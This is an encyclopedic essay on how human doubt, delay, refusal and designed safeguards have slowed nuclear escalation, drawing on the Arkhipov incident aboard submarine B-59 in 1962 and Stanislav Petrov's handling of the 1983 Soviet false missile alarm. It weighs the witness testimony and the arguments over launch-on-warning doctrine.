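# Human hesitation and friction as brakes on military escalation

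## What a human brake on escalation is

Escalation is a step that makes a conflict wider or more violent, and a human brake on escalation is a person's delay, doubt or refusal that stops or slows such a step. The two people mentioned most often are Soviet officers. Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning in 1983 to be false, and Vasily Arkhipov, by later accounts, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine in October 1962. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people who study the period disagree about how much of that record is due to officers like these. The disagreement matters because governments can build on hesitation if it is a dependable property of trained people and the institutions around them, but if it was luck, the next person to receive a warning may not hesitate.

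### From the sensor to the launch crew

The American chain is the better documented one, and Knight-Boyle (2025) traced it step by step for the Federation of American Scientists in *All the King's Weapons*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the command centre at the Pentagon. Warning crews then tell their commanders how confident they are that missiles are coming, which is the first point at which a person can doubt the satellite data. If confidence is high, officers open a conference call and add increasingly senior people until someone brings in the president. They would probably skip the intermediate steps if they saw signs of a massive surprise attack. Ground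 radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, which gives everyone on the call a check on the satellites, though a president could decide before then.

Only the president can order nuclear use, and he may pick a prepared option, ask for a new one or do nothing. The Pentagon centre can turn an order into a coded message of about 150 characters and send it out within a minute. Crews compare the message's codes with a card from a locked safe and turn their keys together at the set time. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can call either back. Once the order is out, people have little chance to stop the launch. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without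 stopping the launch. They would also have little basis for deciding whether to refuse, because a crew underground does not know why the order came.

All of this has to happen during a missile's flight, which lasts about 30 minutes from Russia and about half that from a submarine near the American coast. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, Lewis (2007) quotes Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who described the process as "going to war by checklist".

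People can also stop the chain unintentionally, by being too slow. In 1981 Pentagon analysts studied an attack that opened with submarine missiles, according to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019). The command system would have come under attack three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. The analysts found that no combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. Presidents also had little practice. Jimmy Carter became the first to join a drill of this kind in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024).

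The Soviet warning chain had more links. According to the reconstruction in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the satellite centre reported to the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. The General Staff's duty officer would then set up a call with the political and military leaders, who could issue a preliminary command. This command connected the launch channels but did not order a launch; in normal peacetime conditions, the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to fire. However, some alarms apparently went up the chain automatically, before any officer had given an opinion.

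### Four ways of braking

Delay leaves the decision open. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses point out that a president can always hold fire and keep gathering information, though they add that this could sometimes leave the country worse off. Officers can delay too. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who gets an unexplained order from the president should first ask for more information. Spending ten minutes on questions does no harm if no missiles are in the air, but if missiles are twelve minutes away, it amounts to deciding not to fire before they land.

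A person who disbelieves a report of an attack, as Petrov did, may still be willing to fire if the attack is real. Disbelief depends on background knowledge. Podvig writes that Soviet operators knew their equipment was unreliable and expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis. Both reasons for disbelief can weaken. Operators who have a better system and trust it will doubt its reports less, and a false report of an attack is easier to believe during a real crisis.

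Refusal means disobeying an order, and it is the riskiest brake for the person who applies it. American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and someone who refuses a lawful order in wartime can face the death penalty. In practice, people who refuse an order often also doubt that it is genuine. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, while the others decided the order was a mistake and ignored it.

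Engineers, lawyers and staff officers far from the crisis create designed friction by requiring a second key, a code or an extra command. Examples include the two-person rule, which lets nobody carry out a critical step alone, the Soviet preliminary command, and the permissive action link, a lock on the weapon that opens only with a code from higher authority. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. These safeguards don't depend on anyone's courage, but they do have to work as described. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Secretary of the Air Force assured President Kennedy that the first Minuteman missiles, then going into silos in Montana, would take hours to launch because of special safety conditions. In fact, as the National Security Archive notes, crews could have launched them immediately.

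### Friction in Clausewitz

The idea of friction in war goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote in *On War*: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares it to a traveller with two easy stages left at the end of the day, who finds no fresh horses, then bad roads and a dark night. An army looks like a single machine, but it consists of individuals, and even the most insignificant of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make this worse. Chance also causes friction, as when fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz groups danger, exertion, information and friction together as "general friction", so the term also covers doubtful reports.

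Clausewitz wrote for commanders, who must overcome friction through experience and will to make their plans work. Anyone who fears a mistaken attack has reason to value that friction, but it slows corrections as readily as attacks. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent a statewide warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert, longer than a missile needs to arrive from Russia. Much of the friction Clausewitz describes also involves no judgement, so if rain delays a battalion and a battle never starts, nobody can be credited with restraint.

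### Launch on warning and retaliation after ride-out

How much one officer's judgement matters depends largely on when a country plans to fire. Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports, before any enemy warhead has exploded, while retaliation after ride-out means firing only after enemy warheads have exploded on the country's own territory. American officials also use the term "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as firing after warning of an attack but before the first impact, so it largely overlaps with launch on warning.

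Missiles in silos are fixed targets, and launching on warning gets them out before the enemy can hit them. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that having this option would make a Soviet strike on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Paul Nitze, usually a hawk on the Soviet Union, thought launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. Pentagon analysts under Carter wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but that policy should not require it. Ronald Reagan chose an ambiguous policy. The United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would keep Moscow unsure how it would respond.

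The Soviet Union chose ride-out in the late 1960s. Podvig gives two main reasons: American missiles were not yet accurate enough to disarm the Soviet force, and Soviet radars would detect an attack too late to leave time for a decision. In the early 1980s the Soviet military began preparing to fire during an attack, but only after the first explosions. Blair instead held that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning, and the documentary record is too thin to settle the matter. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a ground for nuclear use, which may describe a real plan or may be meant to worry an attacker. China is developing a similar posture, which gives false signals and malfunctions more chances to cause escalation, according to a Jamestown Foundation analysis.

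Under launch on warning, a leader must decide with little more than sensor reports and the crews' opinion of them. An officer may help start a war by endorsing a false alarm, or lose the country's land-based missiles by dismissing a real attack, and there is hardly any time to correct either error. Under ride-out, a false alarm becomes clear when the predicted moment of impact passes and nothing explodes, so the officer's doubt is still useful but the outcome no longer depends on it. In the United States, the president decides whether to launch on warning or wait. Submarines might well survive a first strike, so, as the Congressional Research Service observes, he could delay the response even though the system allows a prompt one.

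### Four views of the record

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, Patricia Lewis, Williams and colleagues reviewed thirteen near misses, events that could have led to nuclear use but did not. They concluded that individual decisions, often in disobedience of protocol, had "saved the day" on several occasions. They also wrote that the world had been lucky. Those decisions are evidence of luck if the right person happened to be on duty, but not if most trained officers would have done the same.

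Podvig gives more of the credit to layered safeguards. He thinks the Soviet command would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false whatever Petrov reported, and that even a mistaken belief in it would have led at most to the preliminary command. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas made a similar technical argument in a study of launch on warning, writing that there was only an "infinitesimal" chance that two warning systems measuring different phenomena would raise matching false alarms at the same time. Their argument holds only if no single cause can mislead both systems.

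Another view is that people are the danger as often as they are the brake. The political scientist Michael Wallace, interviewed in *Untrustworthy PALS* (Banner, 1986), said that more than 6,900 Americans had lost access to nuclear weapons within eighteen months because of drug use, alcoholism, serious crime or disturbed behaviour. The figure shows both that unreliable people had access and that screening caught them. A Soviet case from January 1978 is clearer evidence of the danger. The commander of a radar site, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The result was reported up the chain of command as a missile attack from China.

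Each of these views depends on a counterfactual, a reasoned claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Testimony is often the only source for what an officer was thinking, but it cannot show what the officer's superiors would have done with a different report. For Soviet incidents, there are also almost no documents to check it against. Declassified papers, which are far more plentiful on the American side, establish dates and record what officials believed at the time, including their errors. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed eleven minutes for crews to carry out a launch order, while Blair, who had served on such a crew, said it took three at most. Rules and devices are the natural evidence for the safeguards view because they show who may act and what the equipment permits, but they don't show how frightened people behave.

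Statistics bear most directly on the role of luck, since a long run of false alarms without a launch counts against the idea that each had an even chance of causing one. An analyst in the Nixon White House reported that half of the initial reports from one over-the-horizon radar system were false. But the record of false alarms has a selection effect, because only some become known, and if one had led to a launch, there might be no survivors to record it. Experiments avoid this problem by changing one factor at a time, such as the deadline or the source of advice, and recording who hesitates, though participants know the danger isn't real.

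Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The modernisation of American nuclear command has made the use of AI in these systems a current question. There is therefore no purely human record to compare with an automated one. In 1983, a computer algorithm had already declared a missile attack, and the alarm had gone up the chain of command, before Petrov gave his opinion.

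## The submarine B-59 in October 1962

Vasily Arkhipov's reputation rests on a few minutes aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962. No published document from that year describes what the officers said to one another, so the evidence comes from people who spoke more than thirty years later. Most of them agree that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the Americans were attacking and called for his nuclear torpedo, but they disagree about where the boat was at the time and what changed his mind.

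### Four submarines near Cuba

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay, near Murmansk, on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, including a nuclear one with a range of 19 kilometres and a yield of 15 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know the boats had nuclear torpedoes. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the four boats' brigade. Dubivko, the captain of B-36, recalls in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that the brigade commander sailed on B-4 and Arkhipov on B-59. In *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, Drent (2003) checked the first Russian and American books on the episode against US Navy records.

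Soviet engineers had designed the boats for northern waters, but the sea near Cuba was about 30°C. The air inside reached 45 to 65°C, and on B-36 each man got 250 grams of drinking water a day. A diesel submarine also has to surface, or at least raise an air pipe, to run its engines and recharge its batteries, and American aircraft made that dangerous. Contact with Moscow was poor, and B-36 once needed 48 attempts to get a radio report through. The crews followed the crisis mainly through American public broadcasts. Dubivko's men learned from them that President Kennedy had announced a blockade and warned of a possible thermonuclear conflict.

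The Americans had tried to prevent a misunderstanding by setting a signalling procedure. Their ships would drop four or five small explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them was to surface and head east. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that Kennedy's advisers discussed the charges on 24 October, and that his brother Robert noted that these minutes were the president's "time of greatest worry". The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but it may have gone no further. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders told interviewers they never received it. The American author Peter Huchthausen, however, wrote that Moscow relayed it to the boats on 25 October. Drent accepts this but notes that Huchthausen's book contains much imagined dialogue.

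Even a captain who knew the signal code might have doubted that the explosions he heard were signals. John Peterson, who served on the destroyer Beale, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that his shipmates packed hand grenades into cardboard tubes so that they would sink deep and explode close to the submarine's hull.

### Under water and on the tower

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old lieutenant who led B-59's nine radio interceptors. American aircraft had been following the submarine since early morning, and destroyers had joined them by late afternoon. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says the batteries were almost flat, men on watch were fainting from heat and carbon dioxide, and one explosion was so much stronger than the rest that the crew thought they were finished. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, sent for the officer in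 charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started above them, and that the crew would die but sink all the ships. In Orlov's account, much of the restraint that followed was Savitsky's own, as he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Arkhipov's only known public statement describes a different scene. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) was answering a 1995 newspaper article that drew on interviews with Orlov and that he considered a slander on Soviet commanders. He places the danger after B-59 had surfaced at night. Aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, where officers stand when a submarine is on the surface, with searchlights on and, he said, cannons firing. A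 captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had fired at it or past it. However, the light dazzled Savitsky so much that he could not give any orders, and when he could see again the plane was clearly firing wide. Arkhipov does not mention an order for the nuclear torpedo or anything that he did himself.

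Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, described the incident to Svetlana Savranskaya in a July 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) later summarised. He said that Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which was nuclear, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. In his account, Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. Ketov was on another submarine that night, so he must have heard this from others.

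Two more of B-59's officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, left recollections that the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. According to Peace News's summary, both men, like Orlov, remember an order to ready the nuclear torpedo while the boat was submerged. Leonenko also describes a second order on the surface. In his version, Savitsky had already scrambled down to the control room and was giving orders when the signals officer got stuck in the stairway behind him. Arkhipov, still above, saw the message from the destroyer Cony and shouted down to stop. Ketov's account differs in that the blocked stairway kept Savitsky on the tower.

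Gary Slaughter, the Cony's communications officer, also described the surface scene from the American side in Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He remembers a patrol plane dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs, and the submarine turning until its bow tubes faced his ship. The Russians may have mistaken the flashes from these devices for gunfire. The Cony's captain told Slaughter to apologise by flashing light, and Savitsky acknowledged the apology. Slaughter's memory has problems too. He recalls sending over bread and cigarettes, but Drent found no record of the gift in the Cony's log and considers it almost certainly apocryphal.

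| Witness | Where he was | When his account became public |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Inside B-59, not on the tower | 1995 through a journalist, then in detail in 2002 |
| Arkhipov | On B-59's tower | 1997 |
| Slaughter | On the Cony | 2002 |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | On B-59, but neither witnessed the exchange on the tower | After Orlov |
| Ketov | On B-4 | Interviewed in 2012 |

Peace News suggests that both scenes happened, one under water and the other on the surface a few hours later, and nothing in the American logs rules this out. The surface scene is better supported, at least for the lights and the confusion, because men from opposite sides describe them. But neither Arkhipov nor Slaughter reports hearing an order for the torpedo. The evidence for that order comes from Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov, and at second hand from Ketov. Burr and Blanton noted that in 2002 the other submarine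 commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. Ketov was one of those commanders, yet ten years later he described the order himself. He may have learned more in the meantime, or stopped protecting a dead colleague.

### Did three officers have to agree?

In the most popular account, repeated in the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted*, the three top officers on board had to agree before anyone could launch the torpedo, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) presents this as the usual story but notes that the details are controversial. Michael Krepon's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) instead describes a private pact, rather than a navy regulation, in which the three officers promised each other to fire only if all of them voted for it.

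Orlov mentions neither. In his account Savitsky consults two officers, and nobody votes. The idea of a rule does have an informed supporter in Savranskaya, who told a journalist in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. But the known versions of the firing instructions contain no such requirement, and they also contradict each other:

- Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who interviewed Orlov, wrote that only a special order from the minister of defence could release the nuclear torpedoes.
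- Ketov, whom Stricker (2023), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes, remembered an admiral's spoken instructions. The captains could use the weapon if the enemy holed the hull below the waterline, if he holed it above the waterline, or if Moscow gave the order. The admiral then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards.
- Arkhipov cited a written instruction that allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if someone attacked his boat. He quoted nothing about nuclear ones.

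*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), sent the same day, forbade nuclear use without orders from Moscow. It does not settle the question, because it was addressed to the Soviet commander in Cuba and concerned missiles and aircraft, while the submarines took their orders from the naval staff in Moscow.

Firing the nuclear torpedo would have exceeded Savitsky's authority under Mozgovoi's version of the orders. It would also have exceeded it under Ketov's, since no witness mentions the hole in B-59's hull that would have permitted firing. This is only modestly reassuring, because a captain who believes the war has begun may not check whether his orders allow him to fire.

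There is better evidence for a different second person, the officer who looked after the torpedo. Stricker writes that this officer slept beside it, had to prepare it for use and had the only keys to load it. According to Huchthausen, Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130 ordered his torpedo tubes made ready, including the one with the nuclear torpedo, and the officer who looked after that torpedo warned him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it "because we would go up with it if we did".

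According to Orlov, Savitsky directly ordered the torpedo officer to prepare the weapon. The National Security Archive concludes that, in the incident on the surface, Savitsky's command never reached that officer. No witness describes Savitsky telling the officer to fire.

### What stopped the torpedo

Arkhipov probably had enough rank to make Savitsky listen to him, but it is less certain that he could forbid Savitsky to do anything. Both men were captains of the second rank, and Drent writes that Arkhipov, as the brigade's chief of staff, shared command of the boat. Peace News calls Arkhipov the commander of all four submarines, but Dubivko names another man in that post.

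Temperament is harder to judge, because everyone who described the two men already knew how the crisis ended. Arkhipov's widow remembered him as modest and soft-spoken, and Orlov calls Savitsky emotional. But Arkhipov's calm would have been little use on the surface if he had not been standing where he could see the Cony's light. The Cony's captain chose to signal an apology when he could have gone on harassing the submarine, so American restraint also helped prevent escalation.

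The blocked stairway and the dazzling light were friction in Clausewitz's sense. If Ketov is right, the signals officer blocking the stairway gave Arkhipov a few seconds to read the situation. If the stairway had been clear, Savitsky might have gone below and the boat might have dived before anyone understood the signal.

Arkhipov's presence was also partly luck. The navy had spread the brigade's staff across the four boats, and if he had sailed on B-4, which the Americans never forced to surface, he could not have intervened on B-59. B-59 might still have held its fire without him. American ships held B-36 under water for 35 hours and B-130 for more than 14, and both surfaced without using their nuclear torpedoes. Shumkov's torpedo officer objected, and Shumkov himself wanted to stay alive. Three boats are too few to prove much, but they suggest that restraint in the brigade did not depend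 on one man.

### From one torpedo to a wider war

When the story came out in October 2002, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told reporters that Arkhipov had "saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). That is literally true only if several things would have happened had he been absent.

The crew would have had to prepare and fire the torpedo. The weapon would probably have worked, since a similar one had sunk two target destroyers in a 1957 test and one of the four boats had fired a live one in 1961. Drent places the carrier Randolph 13 miles (at least 21 kilometres) away, beyond the torpedo's range, although popular accounts make an aircraft carrier the target. The destroyers were much closer. Slaughter puts the Cony about 60 metres from B-59 after the submarine surfaced, and a nuclear explosion at that distance would have killed both crews.

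The United States would then have had to reply with nuclear weapons. Burr and Blanton state that it would have done so, and their source is a telephone interview with one retired admiral. The American carriers did have nuclear depth charges on board. The Navy's most urgent task would presumably have been to find the other submarines before they fired too. Dubivko writes that he was expecting the signal to start combat operations "from one hour to the next". A hunt for his boat with live depth charges, and perhaps nuclear ones, seems the most likely route to a second nuclear explosion.

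Finally, the fighting would have had to spread from the sea to Cuba, Europe or the two countries' own territory. The timing was bad, because Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba only hours earlier. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, argues that a chain of inadvertent events at sea could have led to global nuclear war, and that does seem to have been possible.

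Nobody has reliable odds for any of these steps. Purely as an illustration, suppose that without Arkhipov there was a one-in-three chance of a launch, then an even chance of a nuclear reply, and then an even chance that the war spread. The overall risk of a wider war would be one in twelve, which is far from certain but still appalling for one evening.

Orlov himself thought an accident was the greater danger, because exhausted men were handling failing equipment. Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who studied the naval side of the crisis, agreed and gave the example of an accidental torpedo launch, which Arkhipov's good sense would not have prevented.

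### What the witnesses can settle

American sailors recorded in their logs when B-59 surfaced, which ships surrounded it and that the two sides exchanged light signals. No comparable record from inside the submarine is available. In December 1962 the brigade's officers drafted a report for Moscow in which they complained at length about American harassment but did not mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive, which thinks Arkhipov probably wrote the draft, takes the omission as a sign that the officers meant to keep the incident secret. They may also have left it out because it was less dramatic than Orlov remembered.

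Later accounts are not fully independent of earlier ones, because anyone who spoke after 2002 could have read Orlov first. Agreement between such witnesses is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Komarov (2022), in *Podvodniki v Karibskom krizise*, a Russian history of the submarines, complains that the memoirs veterans published in 2012 are one-sided and cite no documents, and that the Russian navy has never released a reliable account of its own. Mistakes also build up in retelling. Stricker moves the encounter to 29 October and turns Savitsky's first name and patronymic, Valentin Grigorievich, into a separate person, a political officer who does some of the shouting.

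The testimony shows that frightened, exhausted men misread American signals while they had a nuclear weapon aboard. It is much weaker evidence of who persuaded whom, and it cannot show what Savitsky would have done alone. Russian files on the operation, still closed in 2022, might show what the captains' firing orders were. They may show less about what happened on the tower, because the officers who reported to Moscow seem to have left it out of their accounts.

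## Soviet and Russian false alarms and the officers who doubted them

Arkhipov's role on B-59 remains uncertain, but there is little dispute about what Stanislav Petrov did on 26 September 1983. When Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches, he told his superiors that the alarm was false. The argument is about how much his report mattered. A warning would have had to pass through several command centres before a launch, and the Soviet Union may not have been prepared to fire on a warning alone.

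### The night of 26 September

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Oko early-warning satellites. Soviet radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes' warning. The satellites could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting the launch itself, as Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). But the system was new, and the military had formally accepted it only in December 1982.

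Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer rated the report as highly reliable. More reports followed within minutes, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's team began to panic, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). Before any officer had assessed the alarm, the computer had sent it to the command centre of the early-warning army, and it apparently went on to the General Staff. Petrov's superiors therefore knew about the alarm and were waiting for someone to tell them whether to believe it.

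His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also checked the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Podvig gives no reason for this, while Chatham House, in a later analysis, attributes it to poor weather. A clear picture with no missile in it would have been good evidence against an attack, but an obscured one would have been no evidence either way. The radars could not help yet, because real missiles would still have been below their horizon.

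Petrov later gave three main reasons for his disbelief. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year. He expected any American attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles. And he knew the system was new and false alarms happened. Chatham House adds that the very high reliability rating made him suspicious, since he believed the system could not technically reach that level of certainty. He had an engineering background, had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

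He was still unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. Calling it false was defensible even at those odds. If he was wrong, the radars would show the missiles within minutes and his superiors could correct him, whereas confirming a false alarm would have pushed them towards a decision they might not be able to reverse.

A commission that reported to the minister of defence found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues have reconstructed how that could have happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But close to the autumn equinox, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the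 sun. High clouds over the base, above most of the air that should have absorbed the light, could have reflected sunlight to the satellite one after another, and the computer would have counted each reflection as another launch.

The cloud explanation is an informed guess, but it would explain why the crew found no fault, since no component would have broken. It would also mean that the five reports were one error repeated, so the last four added no evidence of an attack. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the same fields from a different angle. Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat. He told a newspaper in 2004 that if the military had decorated him, it would have had to blame the people who built the system.

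### If Petrov had confirmed the alarm

One way to test the claim that Petrov prevented a war is to suppose that he had reported a real attack, with everything else unchanged, and trace the alarm up the chain of command. This means assessing what the people at each stage would have known, what they could have done, and how likely they were to pass the error on. The probability of a launch is the product of the probabilities at each stage, each conditional on the error having reached that stage.

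The early-warning army's command centre supervised the radar units as well as the satellites. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, its officers would have had a satellite report and his endorsement, but nothing from the radars. Real missiles would have appeared on radar roughly halfway through their flight, so the duty officers would then have had to explain why the radars had not detected any of the five reported missiles.

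An earlier alarm gives some idea of how this centre handled false reports. On 13 January 1978, training data from a radar site produced a false report of a Chinese attack, which reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary warheads were due to land. In March 1979 the system processed an American missile trajectory meant for calibration as if it were real. Nobody began the procedure for retaliation in either case. The 1978 alarm is the closest there is to a test of the counterfactual, because a false report got past the unit that produced it and people higher up caught it. However, the supposed attacker was China rather than the United States, and 1978 was a calmer year. Seven minutes would also have been an uncomfortably short margin if commanders had intended to fire before impact.

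The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces would have received the alarm along with the army's assessment, and would probably have relied heavily on that assessment. An extra set of officers would not necessarily have caught the error. On 1 September, less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

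Alarms reached the General Staff's central command post fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there considered acting on the one Petrov handled. But Petrov's account suggests that General Staff officers were telephoning him for more information. They evidently wanted his opinion, and if he had confirmed the alarm, the duty officer would have had a reason to contact the country's leaders.

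The conference call would probably have had to include the general secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. Yuri Andropov, the general secretary in 1983, was seriously ill. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, remembered Andropov as probably the only Soviet leader he served under who thought an attack could come at any moment.

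Yet Andropov had also considered that the Americans might launch by accident. In January 1983 he told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the person at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict", according to a record described by the National Security Archive (2018). He might therefore have taken five missiles for an accident. But he also told Vogel that such missiles could lead to war if they landed on Soviet territory.

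The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button, and checked with his defence minister that it was definitely an exercise.

In Podvig's view, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command. He thinks the threshold for issuing it was not especially high, because it launched nothing. But it would have removed a safeguard and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and found that the leadership was gone. A second error that night would therefore have met fewer obstacles than the first.

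The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and there would have been none. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. He thinks the leaders might have held back even after a single real explosion, assuming it was an accident.

Human review at several stages offers less protection if the same fear affects every stage. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three centres above Petrov would catch nine false alarms in ten. Only one in a thousand would then be believed at every centre and reach the leaders. If fear meant that each centre caught only one in two, one in eight would get through. Waiting for explosions would still expose a false alarm, however frightened the officers were, because no missiles would land. What would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack therefore depends mainly on whether frightened leaders would have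 waited.

### Would they have waited?

Podvig accepts that once the preliminary command had gone out, the leaders could technically have ordered a launch on early-warning data alone, but he argues that they had little reason to. Soviet planners expected to lose much of their land-based force and still be able to retaliate. One document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Five incoming missiles could not have threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate, so the leaders would have lost very little by waiting.

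The main documentary challenge comes from the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), which the National Security Archive (2025) published in November 2025. In its own words, the Archive presented it as showing that the Soviet Union "indeed employed a doctrine of nuclear Launch on Warning". The CIA assessment attributes to Soviet doctrine a "strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". Preemption differs from launch on warning because it means firing before the enemy has launched anything.

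The CIA analysts were also writing about a war in Europe. They expected the Soviet threshold for a nuclear strike to fall when Warsaw Pact armies broke through NATO's first main defence line and again at the Rhine. No such war was under way in September 1983. The assessment still gives Petrov's first reason some support. The analysts judged that the Soviet military thought an early, massive NATO nuclear strike unlikely, and the Warsaw Pact had not simulated one in a major exercise since 1979. His scepticism about a sudden attack was probably common among Soviet officers.

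Still, a military that plans to fire on signs of enemy preparation may not always wait for explosions. General Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff, recalled that a 1983 Soviet exercise rehearsed a preemptive strike in a scenario where Soviet forces had reliable data that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, lists launch on warning among the three types of nuclear strike that the Cold War produced, and sees no reason to think current strategies have dropped any of them.

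Translation may explain part of the disagreement. Russian has one term for a strike ordered before any impact and another for a strike ordered after the first impacts, while the rest of the attack is still arriving. Western writers often translate both as "launch on warning".

Another objection to Podvig's case is that the September 1983 alarm came at an unusually tense time. The KGB had been looking for signs of a Western first strike since 1981, and people who expect an attack are more likely to believe a report of one. Chatham House argues that this climate made the alarm more credible than it would have been at other times in the Cold War.

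But Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, remembered frightening situations that year without any sense of an immediate threat of attack. He thought the KGB exaggerated military matters it did not understand. Gelii Batenin, also of the General Staff, recalled great tension but no fear of imminent war. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on defence, disagreed, saying his department had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period". All three spoke years later, knowing that no attack had come. If they remembered correctly, the officers best placed to judge the threat were calmer than the politicians and spies around them.

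A formal alert might have mattered more than the general mood. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian command system, putting the troops on high alert would probably mean switching their command system from regular duty to combat mode. A false alarm during such an alert would have reached a command system much closer to issuing orders.

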